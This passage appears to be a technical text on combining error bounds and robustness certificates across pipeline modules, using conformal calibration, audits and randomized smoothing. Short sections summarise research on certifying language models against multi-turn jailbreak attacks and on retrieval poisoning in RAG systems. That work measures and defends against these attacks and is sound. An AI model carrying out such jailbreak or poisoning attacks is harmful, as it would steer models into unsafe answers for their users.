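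Conformal prediction needs a similar check because its basic guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so one particular set may produce a pipeline that misses the target. Li tested a two-stage system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack, using six language models on two datasets. With a target of 90%, both stages' answer sets contained the correct labels 92.7% of the time on average, but one of the twelve model-dataset combinations reached only 89.4%. To certify the pipeline it has installed, an office should compute upper limits on error from test inputs not used for calibration.

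### When real inputs differ from test inputs

A larger sample does not help if it comes from the wrong distribution. If the total variation distance between the test and real distributions is at most t, the probability of any event differs by at most t. A guarantee of 91% on test forms then becomes 91% − t on real ones. If the test set leaves out the faded forms, which make up 10% of the traffic, then t ≤ 0.1 and the guarantee falls to 81%. But the office could do this calculation only if it knew how many forms were missing, because total variation is hard to estimate reliably from samples.

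In *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation*, Reeb, Patel and colleagues (2023) use a different distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, which can be estimated from samples. They want to bound a real system's failure rate without testing the whole system. They have a simulation with one model per component, and some measured inputs and outputs for each real component. The system fails when its final output, a single number, exceeds a threshold. Their method has four steps.

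1. Run the simulation and record the signals passing between components.
2. Estimate or bound the distance between the real and simulated inputs.
3. Take the components in order. For each one, consider every way of weighting its measured input–output pairs that keeps the inputs within the known distance of the simulated ones. Find the weighting whose outputs are furthest from the simulated outputs, and use that distance as the limit for the next component.
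4. Among all final output distributions within the last distance, find the one with the highest probability of failure.

The third step allows for inaccurate models as well as different inputs, because it compares real measurements with simulated signals. The result is a proven upper bound only if the measured inputs include every input the component will receive in use and, if the component behaves randomly, its full output distribution is known at each of them. Reeb and colleagues acknowledge that this nearly amounts to knowing the components completely. With fewer measurements the bound is an estimate, and the number of measurements needed to cover the possible inputs grows exponentially with the inputs' dimension.

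They tested the method on eight benchmark problems, with 100 measurements per component and 500 simulation runs. They set each threshold so that the true failure probability was 1%, which makes any bound below 1% invalid. One rival method applied the Clopper–Pearson bound to the simulated failures without accounting for differences between the simulation and the real system. The other used the component measurements to train a second set of models, and used the disagreement between the two simulations as a safety margin. The table gives the share of invalid bounds among 40 runs in each setting.

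| Simulation | Discrepancy propagation | Clopper–Pearson | Second set of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate models, same inputs | 5.0% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Inaccurate models, same inputs | 0% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Accurate models, different inputs | 0% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| Inaccurate models, different inputs | 0% | 67.5% | 75.0% |

The different inputs were chosen to make the test hard by keeping the simulated outputs away from the failure threshold. Both competing methods failed to detect the change because neither uses the real inputs.

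The valid bounds were often very loose, though. For a true failure probability of 1%, average bounds ranged from 1.1% to 93%. Dividing a system into components sometimes made them looser. With accurate models and the same inputs, the bound for one problem rose from 1.1% with a single component to 8.9% with five, and the bound for another rose from 23% to 36% with four. For a third problem, dividing the system lowered the bound slightly. Reeb and colleagues say the bounds are larger than safety-relevant applications typically require, and suggest using them as a check before expensive real-world tests. The benchmark systems also had at most 16 input numbers, whereas the office's scans have a million pixels, far too many to cover with measurements.

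A stage's guarantee can fail completely if it makes no allowance for a change of inputs. Li took traffic classifiers fine-tuned and calibrated on one of two datasets and ran them on the other, which used the same five categories. Calibration had limited each classifier's error rate to 5%, half of the pipeline's 10% budget. Li tested six models in both directions, with 2,000 inputs each, and in all twelve tests the returned set of categories never contained the correct one. A pipeline that relied on this stage would have failed on every input, however good the next stage was.

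The classifiers' top choices were correct on between 0.6% and 78% of inputs, so not all of them had become inaccurate. The problem came from calibration, when they gave the right answers probabilities close to 100%, which set a threshold they could not reach on unfamiliar traffic. One model had to give the correct category a probability of at least 98.8% to include it, but the highest it gave on the new data was 86.6%.

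Kotte's three-stage system used thresholds set on news text to hold for 90% of inputs at each stage. The share of inputs on which every stage stayed within its threshold fell from 86.5% on news to 64.8% on Twitter posts and 59.0% on Wikipedia text. Dividing the 10% error budget among the stages instead raised the share to 100% on both Twitter and Wikipedia. The stricter thresholds happened to leave enough room for the change in text, but dividing the budget did not protect Li's classifiers.

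Li's failures were visible because the classifiers returned an empty set on at least 96% of inputs. The office can look for a similar sign without knowing the correct answers. An output without a large enough radius counts as a failure, so if the document-type classifier fails to certify a radius of 0.25 on clearly more than 5% of incoming forms, its error rate must have risen above 5%. This check misses wrong answers with large radii, so someone still has to check a sample of the results by hand.

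## Tightening the union bound with data on joint failures

The union bound counts a form once for every module that fails on it. If the classifier and the code reader both fail on a faded form, the sum of the error rates includes that form twice, although the pipeline fails on it only once. An office that tests all its modules on the same forms can measure this double counting and correct for it.

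For two modules, the correction is exact. Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates and q₁₂ the overlap, the probability that both modules fail on the same input. Then

probability that at least one fails = p₁ + p₂ − q₁₂.

The office's classifier fails on 5% of forms and its code reader on 3%. If both fail on the same 2% of forms, at least one fails on 6%, which is below the union bound of 8%.

Papers often report the correlation ρ between the failures instead of the overlap. The overlap is q₁₂ = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), so the 2% overlap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.50. Li recommends certifying the overlap because it is an ordinary proportion, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies directly.

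### Why subtracting every pair goes too far

With three or more modules, subtracting the overlap of every pair from the union bound gives a lower bound on the failure probability, so the result can't serve as a guarantee. The formula correctly counts an input once when one or two modules fail on it, but it counts the input zero times when three fail and a negative number of times when more do.

| Modules that fail on the input | Times counted in the sum | Pairs subtracted | Net count |
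|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

The net count is never above 1, and it is too low whenever three or more modules fail together. Li gives the extreme case of modules that all fail on the same inputs. If three modules fail on the same 5% of forms, the formula gives 15% − 15% = 0, but the pipeline fails on 5%.

### The spanning-tree bound

A valid upper bound subtracts fewer pairs. Picture each module as a point, and draw lines between some of the points so that the lines connect all of them without forming a loop. This is a spanning tree, and for K modules it always has K − 1 lines. For any such tree,

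failure probability ≤ sum of the error rates − sum of the overlaps along the tree.

To prove this, take an input on which m ≥ 1 modules fail. The sum of the error rates counts it m times. The tree's lines between those modules form no loop, so there are at most m − 1 of them, and the formula subtracts the input at most m − 1 times. The input's net count is therefore at least 1, and averaging over all inputs gives the bound.

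Every tree gives a valid bound, and the best tree has the largest total overlap. Kruskal's algorithm finds it by going through the pairs in decreasing order of overlap and keeping each one unless it would close a loop. Suppose three modules each have an error rate of 0.05, with overlaps of 0.02 between the first and second, 0.03 between the first and third, and 0.01 between the second and third. The best tree uses 0.03 and 0.02, so the bound is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. Subtracting all three overlaps would give 0.09, which is correct only if the three modules never all fail on the same input.

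*Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) credits the bound to Hunter in 1976 and Worsley in 1982. An earlier bound by Kounias allows only star-shaped trees, in which one module connects to all the others. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) applies these bounds to a robot's risk over a whole journey, and tries a chain that links each time step to the next. A chain is convenient for a pipeline too, because the engineer has to measure only how often each pair of neighbouring modules fails together.

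### What pairwise data cannot determine

A pipeline's failure rate may be uncertain even when every module's error rate and every pairwise overlap are known exactly. Li proves this with two hypothetical three-module pipelines. In both, each module fails on 50% of inputs and each pair fails together on 27%. The pipelines differ in how often all three modules fail together, so their overall failure rates also differ.

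| Number of modules that fail | First pipeline | Second pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 4% |
| Exactly one | 0% | 69% |
| Exactly two | 69% | 0% |
| All three | 4% | 27% |

The first pipeline fails on 73% of inputs and the second on 96%. If the modules failed independently, the rate would be 87.5%. The second pipeline fails more often than that, even though failures in every pair of its modules have a positive correlation of 0.08. So positive correlations between pairs do not justify multiplying the modules' success rates.

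The spanning-tree bound for these figures is 150% − 54% = 96%, which equals the second pipeline's failure probability. Li proves that for three modules no method can derive a tighter upper bound from the same data. For four or more, a tighter bound sometimes exists, and an engineer can find the best one by linear programming, with one unknown for each possible set of failing modules. *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (2026) shows that the general problem is intractable for large numbers of events, but a ten-module pipeline has only 1,024 unknowns, which an ordinary solver can handle easily.

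### Certifying the overlap from a finite audit

The office has to estimate both the error rates and the overlaps from test forms. For a valid certificate, it needs an upper limit on every error rate and a lower limit on every overlap, and all these limits must hold simultaneously with the chosen confidence. It then adds the upper limits and subtracts the lower limits for the overlaps in the best tree. The office may choose the tree after seeing the data, because the limits hold for all the pairs at once.

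In a direct audit, which is simpler, the office counts the test forms on which at least one module fails and computes a single upper limit from that count.

Suppose that on the 1,000 test forms, the classifier fails on 50, the code reader on 30 and the signature detector on 10. The classifier and code reader fail together on 20 forms, the classifier and signature detector on 5, and the code reader and signature detector on 3. All three fail on 2, so at least one module fails on 64 forms. The results below use Clopper–Pearson limits and hold with 95% confidence.

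| Method | Upper limit on failures | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates only | 13.0% | 87.0% |
| Error rates and overlaps | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| Direct audit | 7.8% | 92.2% |

The overlaps improve the guarantee by less than a percentage point, because the office now needs six limits instead of three and each has its own allowance for sampling error. The direct audit has only one such allowance, but it requires all the modules' results on the same forms. The module-by-module method also works with separate test results for each pair, which may be all that is available if the modules come from different suppliers.

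### Li's audits of a traffic classifier

Li compared these methods on the two-stage traffic system, where the second stage chooses among four attack variants. The six language models were open and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The audit inputs were denial-of-service attacks from one dataset and probing attacks from the other, so the results do not cover normal traffic.

For each of the twelve model–dataset combinations, Li made five random splits of the data. Each split used 500 denial-of-service or 150 probing examples to set the conformal thresholds, and the remaining 3,500 or 1,376 for the audit. The five audit sets shared many examples, so pooling them would have overstated the evidence. Li instead computed a 99% confidence limit for each split, which by the union bound gives 95% confidence that all five hold, and averaged the limits.

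Each stage had an error budget of 5%. The table gives averages over the twelve combinations.

| Quantity | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Observed in the audit | 7.3% |
| Direct audit | 8.6% |
| Module-by-module limits, with overlap | 9.9% |
| Union bound on the two budgets | 10.0% |
| Module-by-module limits, without overlap | 10.6% |
| Direct audit with a smaller sample | 12.4% |

The smaller audit had only 397 or 109 examples per split, and its sampling allowance outweighed everything gained by measuring failures directly.

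Overlap explains less than half of the difference between the 10% budget and the observed 7.3%. On probing attacks, each stage usually failed less often than its budget allowed, so the stages' own error rates added up to about 8.4% on average. Overlap accounts for the remaining 1.1 points. An engineer may therefore gain as much from replacing nominal budgets with measured error rates as from measuring overlaps.

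The results also differed greatly between the datasets, which the averages don't show. The direct audit certified a failure rate between 5.2% and 8.3% for all six models on probing attacks, but a rate below 10% for only one model on denial-of-service attacks. The observed failure rates on denial-of-service attacks ranged from 8.7% to 10.6%, so in some cases even an unlimited audit could not have certified 10%.

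Li also estimated the failure rate by putting the measured correlation into the two-module formula. The estimates averaged 8.6%, the same as the direct audit's limit, but they don't account for sampling error. For two of the twelve combinations, the estimate was lower than the observed failure rate.

### How large an audit has to be

The Clopper–Pearson lower limit on an overlap is zero until the audit contains a joint failure. If the true overlap is q, an audit of n inputs contains a joint failure with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n must be about 3/q, which is 150 inputs for an overlap of 2% and 3,000 for 0.1%. Li's twelve combinations needed between 102 and 2,966 inputs.

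Li proves that any procedure with 95% confidence and a 95% chance of detecting the overlap needs at least about 2.3/q inputs, so a cleverer method would not reduce the number needed by much.

The sample needed to certify that the whole pipeline beats a target depends on the margin between the true failure rate and the target. Halving that margin roughly quadruples the sample. If the target is 10% and the true rate is 7.3%, a direct audit needs roughly 1,200 inputs for a 95% chance of certifying the target at 95% confidence. If the true rate is 9%, it needs more than 9,000. An audit can therefore prove that two modules' failures overlap and still fail to certify the target, as happened for five of Li's combinations.

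### A correlation created by the labels

Li's first version of the experiment gave an average correlation of 0.78 between the two stages' failures, an artefact of how the second stage was labelled. Its label was meant to identify the attack technique, but in all 20,958 audited examples it was just another name for the first stage's category, so a model that got the category wrong automatically got the technique wrong too. When Li replaced the second task with a real choice among attack variants, the average correlation fell to 0.30.

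The same thing happens, less completely, whenever a detailed label determines a broader one. Suppose one module identifies a form's exact version, which determines its type. If that module's set of possible versions includes only versions whose types are in the classifier's set, the version module fails whenever the classifier does. With error rates of 3% for the type and 5% for the version, the correlation between their failures is 0.77, even if the two modules have learned nothing in common.

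Such an overlap is real, and the office may subtract it if the installed pipeline has the same labels, but not if the pipeline's second stage does a separate task. After the correction, the average correlation was 0.58 on probing attacks but only 0.01 on denial-of-service attacks, so an overlap measured on one task can be useless for another.

Li also checked whether the remaining correlation arose because the same model performed both stages. On probing attacks, the correlation was 0.513 with one model and 0.509 with two different models, so using a different model for the second stage would not have removed it. It dropped to 0.006 when Li shuffled the examples so that the two stages' results no longer came from the same input. The correlation therefore came from inputs that were hard for every model.

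### The average pipeline and the installed one

A conformal guarantee bounds the failure rate averaged over possible calibration sets, and the installed pipeline can fail much more often than that average. Suppose half of the possible sets produce a pipeline that fails on 5% of inputs, and the other half produce one that fails on 15%. The average is 10%, so a guarantee of at most 10% holds, but an office whose set came from the second half has installed a pipeline that fails on 15%.

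Larger calibration sets reduce this variation. If no scores are tied, the true error rate of a stage calibrated to 5% has a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points with 150 examples and 1.0 with 500. Adding up averaged guarantees for any number of stages gives another averaged guarantee.

An audit on separate inputs avoids the problem, but it covers only the pipeline as tested, so the office needs a new audit if it later recalibrates any module.

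### Calibrating all the stages together

When the engineer can still change the thresholds, Kotte's method, PASC, controls the joint failure rate without a union bound. Each stage scores each input, with higher scores for less certain results. All the stages' scores are within a common threshold exactly when the largest is, so PASC needs to calibrate only the largest score.

1. Run the whole pipeline on n calibration inputs and record the largest stage score for each.
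2. Sort these scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold for every stage. Here α is the permitted joint failure rate.
3. Accept a new result only if all its stage scores are at or below the threshold.

With n = 1,000 and α = 10%, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its largest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001. The probability that it is within the threshold is therefore at least 901/1,001, or just over 90%, regardless of how the stages depend on each other.

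With a target of 90%, PASC kept all the stages of Kotte's three-stage system within the threshold on 96.4% of test inputs, compared with 93.4% for the union bound and 86.5% for separate calibration. Without ties among the scores, PASC should average at most 90.1%. Its result was also 96.4% when the target was 95%, which suggests that many of the scores were tied. However, Kotte presents PASC's higher figure as an advantage, since the stages returned equally small sets of answers under all three methods.

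At a target of 80%, PASC reached only 76.6%. Kotte attributes this to a single threshold working less well at such loose targets, but the theorem's guarantee covers them too. A more likely cause is that the test sentences were harder than the calibration sentences. With a 90% target, the name-finding stage alone succeeded on 86.0% of the test set, but on 90.2% when Kotte mixed the two sets and divided them at random. One unequal split of the error budget under the union bound also reached only 83.4%, although any split of a 10% budget should guarantee 90%.

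The average can also hide low success rates on some sentences. On the 20% of sentences where the name finder was least confident, PASC succeeded 82% of the time, the union bound 67% and separate calibration 30%. All three methods succeeded on all the remaining sentences.

PASC requires every stage's raw score on the same labelled inputs, and the scores should be on comparable scales. Otherwise one stage supplies nearly all the largest scores, and the common threshold is too loose for the others. Li recommends PASC where these conditions hold, and an audit where the modules are fixed or report only success or failure. PASC's guarantee is still an average over calibration sets, so an office that uses it also needs to audit the installed pipeline.

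### Multiplying success rates

Li proves that multiplying success rates is valid with the conditional error rates described earlier, and also when the failures are "associated". This condition applies to all the modules jointly and is stronger than positive correlation between pairs. The pipeline that failed on 96% of inputs shows that positive correlation between pairs is not enough.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) multiplies per-turn probabilities to bound the chance that a conversation stays safe when an attacker tries to lead a language model into harmful answers. Let p be the lowest probability, over every safe state and every permitted message, that the conversation stays safe for one more turn. It then stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. This bound holds even if the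 attacker adapts to each reply, because p already covers the worst safe state and message.

With p = 0.95, the product guarantees 60% safety over 10 turns, 36% over 20 and 8% over 50. The sum rule would guarantee 50% over 10 turns and give no guarantee from 20 onwards. Neither rule gives a useful guarantee for a long conversation unless each turn is extremely safe.

The paper offers two ways to improve on pᵏ. One replaces p with β, the lowest probability that the conversation stays safe and also keeps a set fraction of its distance from the unsafe region. The paper reports an improvement when β is greater than p, but under its own definitions β can never exceed p, because staying safe with enough distance is a special case of staying safe. For one model, the estimates were β = 0.79 and p = 0.78, which can only be due to estimation error.

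The other, more promising idea is to divide conversations into regions and use one probability for staying within a region and another for moving between regions. If 17 turns are each 98% safe and three changes of region are each 70% safe, the product is 24%. Using the worst probability for all 20 turns would give less than 0.1%. The method works only if the attacker cannot force more changes of region than the calculation allows.

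With the two ideas combined, the computed bound for GPT-4o over five turns was 55%, and the model stayed safe in 78% of trials under a gradually escalating attack. The formal claim covers only changes of up to five characters to a reference message, so it does not cover the escalating attack. The calculation also relied on probabilities estimated from sampled messages, which may not include the worst one.

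### Combining confidence in assumptions

The methods so far bound a failure rate over many inputs. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates how likely a safety proof is to apply to a machine at a given moment. Its framework, CoCo, starts with a controller that a verifier has proved safe under stated assumptions. A monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that the assumption currently holds, and CoCo combines the estimates.

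The simplest way to combine the monitors' stated probabilities is to multiply them, which is correct if the monitors are accurate and the assumptions are independent. The error bound for two monitors is weaker than this suggests, and it requires the assumptions to be independent given the combined confidence, as well as two further conditions on the monitors. If each monitor's stated probability is always within 0.05 of the true one and has a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected error of the product is at most 0.14.

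Ruchkin and colleagues tested CoCo in simulation on a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. In each test, one assumption concerned the machine's position or starting conditions and the other its dynamics. The table shows how well each method predicted whether the machine would stay safe or, for the car, reach the top in time. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen successful case receives higher confidence than a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual frequency of success.

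| Method | Car: discrimination | Car: calibration error | Vehicle: discrimination | Vehicle: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.699 | 0.285 | 0.796 | 0.111 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.674 | 0.241 | 0.659 | 0.239 |
| Product | 0.784 | 0.129 | 0.821 | 0.107 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.764 | 0.129 | 0.829 | 0.079 |

The product predicted safety better than either monitor alone. Logistic regression was better calibrated on the vehicle, but it needs data recorded from both monitors at once, while the product lets separate teams develop the monitors.

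Overestimates are the dangerous kind of error here, and the product's confidence was up to 18 percentage points too high in both studies. Training the monitors to be more cautious removed the overestimate for the vehicle but hardly changed it for the car. The car's second monitor became more cautious on average, but it became even more overconfident when it reported at least 90% confidence.

An engineer who doubts the independence assumption can apply the sum rule to the monitors instead. If two monitors give correct probabilities of 0.95 and 0.97 from the same observations, both assumptions hold with probability at least 0.92, compared with 0.9215 under independence. At 0.70 each, the figures are 0.40 and 0.49, so independence matters much more when the probabilities are lower. Neither rule corrects for a monitor whose probabilities are too high.

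## Checking the guarantee when several inputs can change at once

Many modules read more than one input. For example, the office might replace its signature detector with a module that compares the signature on a form with one on file, and an attacker might be able to alter both images. A certificate that assumes one input stays fixed does not cover this attack.

Suppose a module adds two numbers, x and y, and its output flips when the sum reaches 1.5. Both start at zero. If only one can change, its radius is 1.5. If both can change, x = y = 0.75 flips the output. That perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 1.06 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.75. These are the joint radii, because x + y is at most √2 times the ℓ2 norm and at most twice the ℓ∞ norm. With 100 such inputs, each separate radius would still be 1.5, but the joint radius would be 0.15 in ℓ2 and 0.015 in ℓ∞.

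Dividing the separate radii by √2 or 2 does not work in general. If a module's output flips only when x and y both exceed 0.1, changing either one alone has no effect, so both separate radii are infinite. But the joint ℓ∞ radius is 0.1.

Lipschitz constants do combine, because each one holds at every value of the other input. Suppose a module's score moves by at most L₁ per unit of change in x and at most L₂ per unit of change in y, with the other input held at any value. Changing x by a and then y by b moves the score by at most L₁a + L₂b. If the score is M from the decision threshold, the joint ℓ2 radius is at least M/√(L₁² + L₂²), which is 1.06 for the sum. Randomized smoothing can also cover joint changes if every noisy copy has noise in both inputs, because the two then act as one longer input.

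Inputs of different kinds may need separate limits instead of a single norm. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies models that read more than one kind of input, such as a colour image and a depth image of the same road. It limits how many elements, such as pixels, an attacker may alter in each input. The method runs the model on many small random samples of elements from both inputs and takes a vote. Most samples contain no altered elements, so the attacker can change only a limited share of the votes.

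Suppose there are two inputs of 1,000 elements each, and each sample takes ten elements from each input. If an attacker alters five elements in one input, a sample misses all five with probability 95.1%. If the attacker alters five in each input, a sample misses all ten with probability 90.4%. The winning class can therefore lose at most 4.9 percentage points of the vote in the first case and 9.6 in the second. A class with 57% of the vote is guaranteed to keep its majority if five elements change in either input alone, but not if five change in both.

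### Modules that read separate parts of the input

The minimum rule does cover joint changes if each module reads only its own part of the input. Suppose a form has three pages, and the classifier, code reader and signature detector each read a different one. Write the perturbation as δ = (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃), with one part for each page. The proof takes two lines:

‖δ‖₂² = ‖δ₁‖₂² + ‖δ₂‖₂² + ‖δ₃‖₂², so no part is larger than the whole.

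If ‖δ‖₂ is below every module's radius, each part is below its own module's radius, and no output changes.

With radii of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.35, the joint radius is 0.35. The office can also keep the three limits separate, so the first page can change by nearly 0.80 while the other two change by nearly 0.50 and 0.35.

*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) applies the minimum rule to teams of agents that each choose an action from their own observation. The team's radius at each step is the smallest of the agents' radii, and with N agents the chance that any certificate is false is at most Nα. Because this bound grows with the size of the team, Mu and colleagues propose a looser test that limits the expected share of false certificates among those issued. They then leave agents that fail the test out of the minimum, so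 the team's radius no longer guarantees that every agent acts as before.

When the attacker has to change several outputs, separate inputs can give a larger radius than a shared one. In the earlier example, three signature detectors voted on one scan and the certified radius was 0.50. If each detector reads its own scan, the attacker must change one scan by at least 0.35 and another by at least 0.50 to change two votes. The certified ℓ2 radius is therefore √(0.35² + 0.50²), or 0.61. In ℓ∞ it stays at 0.50, because the attacker can make the largest allowed change to every scan at once.

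*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger et al., 2022) uses the same idea to bound how many outputs can change together. Suppose ten modules read separate inputs and each has a radius of 0.5. An attacker with a total ℓ2 budget of 1.0 can change at most four outputs, because each change uses at least 0.5² = 0.25 of the squared budget of 1. Checking each module separately would guarantee nothing, since the budget exceeds every module's radius.

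Their method also works when every output depends on the whole input but mainly on one region, as often happens when a network labels the pixels of an image. For each output, they add little noise to the region that matters most and more elsewhere. The resulting certificates show how sensitive each output is to each region, and an optimization program computes the largest number of outputs that one perturbation could change.

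### A number whose limit depends on a category

Joint changes can also involve both a category and a number. Suppose a sorting machine accepts ordinary parcels of up to 20 kg and fragile ones of up to 18 kg. The label may be wrong, and the scale may be off by up to 1.5 kg. A parcel labelled ordinary weighs 17.5 kg on the scale. If only the weight is wrong, the parcel weighs at most 19 kg, within the ordinary limit. If only the label is wrong, the parcel is fragile but its 17.5 kg is within the fragile limit. But if both are wrong, the machine may have accepted a fragile parcel of 19 kg, which is over the 18 kg limit.

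Let q be the limit for the recorded category, q − Δ the limit for the other category, with Δ > 0, and ε the largest error in the number. A recorded value x passes each check under the following condition.

| What may be wrong | Condition |
|---|---|
| The number only | x ≤ q − ε |
| The category only | x ≤ q − Δ |
| Both | x ≤ q − Δ − ε |

The values that pass both separate checks but fail the joint one are those with

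q − Δ − ε < x ≤ q − max(Δ, ε).

The width of this interval is the smaller of Δ and ε. For the parcels, the interval runs from just above 16.5 kg to 18 kg. Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026) prove in *CAGE* that separate certificates for the categories and numbers in a structured record do not, in general, combine into a joint certificate.

When the category and the number can both change, the joint radius is the smallest of the number's radii across all the categories the item could have. At 17.5 kg, the radius is 2.5 kg for an ordinary parcel and 0.5 kg for a fragile one, so the joint radius is 0.5 kg. This is valid because any change within the joint radius leaves the item in one of these categories, with the number still within that category's radius. If changing only the category can change the answer, the joint radius is zero.

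The number of versions to check grows quickly with the number of fields that can change. A record with eight fields of ten possible values each has 73 versions if at most one field can change, 2,341 if up to two can, and 100 million if all can. If each version needs its own randomized-smoothing certificate, the engineer also has to divide α among them. For 2,341 versions and a total α of 0.001, each certificate based on a unanimous vote needs about 2.1 times as many samples, so all of them together take roughly 5,000 times as many runs as a single certificate.

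Some models make the list unnecessary. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) certifies models that average many small rules, each of which reads one field. The fields do not interact, so the worst effect of changing several is the sum of their separate worst effects. For example, if changing each of three fields can lower the average score by at most 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, changing any two lowers it by at most 0.13. The method subtracts this amount from the model's score before computing the vote under noise in the numerical fields, which determines the radius. With eight fields of ten values each, it looks up only 80 scores. The parcel rule has the same additive form, since a fragile label has the same effect as an extra 2 kg.

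Models without this structure can use the method of *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, which randomizes the categories and numbers together in each sample. The method then uses the resulting vote to calculate how low the vote could fall under each allowed change of categories when the numbers change too. This requires extra arithmetic but no more runs of the model. However, randomizing the categories can make the model less accurate.

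The paper tests the method on census records, using a linear classifier to predict income. When no categories could change, the classifier was correct and certified on more than 30% of records up to a numerical radius of 1.9. When two categories could change, it certified no records beyond 0.75.

A simpler calculation is also valid with this kind of noise, though it may give a smaller radius. Suppose the vote is 95% and changing one category can lower it by at most 15 points, whatever the values of the numerical inputs. The vote after that change is at least 80%, so with σ = 0.5 the usual formula gives a numerical radius of 0.42. Using the original 95% vote would give a radius of 0.82, but that doesn't account for the category change.

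### Changes that enter between modules

The gain rule for chains assumed that an attacker could change only the original scan. Suppose someone can also alter the enhanced page before the cropper reads it. Let e be the change that reaches a module, g the module's gain, and n the new change to its output. The incoming change moves the module's output by at most g·e, and the new change moves it by at most n more. By the triangle inequality, the change reaching the next module is at most

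g·e + n.

The enhancer has a gain of 4. If the scan changes by 0.1 and the enhanced page changes by a further 0.3, the cropper's input changes by up to 4 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.7. This is below the cropper's radius of 0.8, so it picks the same box. The cropper's gain of 0.5 then reduces the change to at most 0.35, well within the code reader's radius of 1.0.

A scan change of size a and a page change of size b are safe together if 4a + b < 0.8. The single ℓ2 radius for both changes is 0.8/√(4² + 1²), or about 0.194, compared with 0.2 when only the scan can change.

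Repeating the calculation along a chain multiplies each new change by the gains of all the later modules. If ten modules each add a change of 0.01, the total is 0.10 when every gain is 1, but 10.2 when every gain is 2. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026) points out that a finite chain has a valid bound even if the gains are above 1. With gains like 2, however, that bound may be too large to use.

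The paper also applies the recursion to replacing one module with another, treating the difference between their outputs as the new change. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, use the recursion for modules that only approximate the correct function, so each adds its own error.

A module with zero gain blocks only changes made before it. In Koomullil's seven-layer example, the budget of 0.12 covers only changes to the user's question. If someone changes the data just before the fourth layer by 0.1, the result could change even though 0.1 is within the budget, because that layer's margin is only 0.08. Koomullil also assigns zero gain to layers that read text with no defined distance. This is safe only if someone has proved that the layer's decision stays the same for every allowed text.

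When documents are altered, counting passages can be easier than measuring a distance. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, divide the retrieved passages into groups and have a language model answer from each group separately. One way they combine the answers is to keep only keywords that appear in enough of them. However it is worded, a malicious passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. Their main tests allowed one malicious passage among ten. On the question-answering benchmark RealtimeQA, the system answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, and for 38% a correct answer was guaranteed even under attack.

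This guarantee covers the answering stage for a fixed question. Suppose a user's rewording changes two of the ten retrieved passages and an attacker replaces another. The answering stage then needs a certificate for three altered passages and one for the reworded question, which the language model also reads. As with categories, an engineer can list the allowed rewordings and certify each one.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) instead gives an upper bound on the deviation that poisoned passages can cause. Such a bound can serve as the new change in the recursion if it uses the same distance metric as the next module's radius.

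### A coverage checklist

Before relying on a set of certificates, an engineer should check the following.

- **What can change?** The list should include stored records, retrieved text and data passing between modules, as well as the original input. It should also include the training data if an attacker can reach it. Most certificates assume a fixed trained model, but *FullCert* (2024) covers changes to the training data and the test input together.
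- **What does each certificate hold fixed?** If any of those inputs can change in service, the certificate does not cover that change.
- **Can one module's inputs change together?** If so, it needs a joint certificate, or a separate one for every allowed value of the inputs that the first certificate holds fixed.
- **Do the limits describe the expected changes?** Rotating a scan slightly can alter many pixels by a large amount, and Cullen and colleagues warn that the usual norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover rotations.
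- **How much change reaches each module?** The total, including any new change, must be below that module's radius.
- **Does the sampling error probability include every certificate?** Each listed category or rewording with its own sampled certificate adds to the total.
- **Which checks have no proof?** Priami's certificate format lets an engineer mark a check as "unsupported", so that the next person to use the certificate can see the gap.

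## Choosing between combined certificates and one certificate for the whole pipeline

An engineer who can run all the modules together may not need to combine certificates, because randomized smoothing treats a model as a black box and can treat the whole pipeline the same way.

1. Add Gaussian noise to the scan.
2. Run every module on the noisy copy and record only the final answer, such as the folder in which the office files the form.
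3. Repeat this for 100,000 copies and compute a lower bound p on the share of the most common answer, as CERTIFY does for a single module.
4. Certify that answer to a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p).

A single certificate for the whole pipeline needs access to all the modules at once, noise at the input they share, and a single sampling error probability α. It needs no gains, even for a chain, because the vote already reflects how the modules pass the noise on. It also covers internal steps that separate certificates can miss. For example, if a low confidence score sends a form to a clerk, "send to the clerk" is another possible answer. The certificate also works with a language model that samples its words, provided each run uses fresh randomness.

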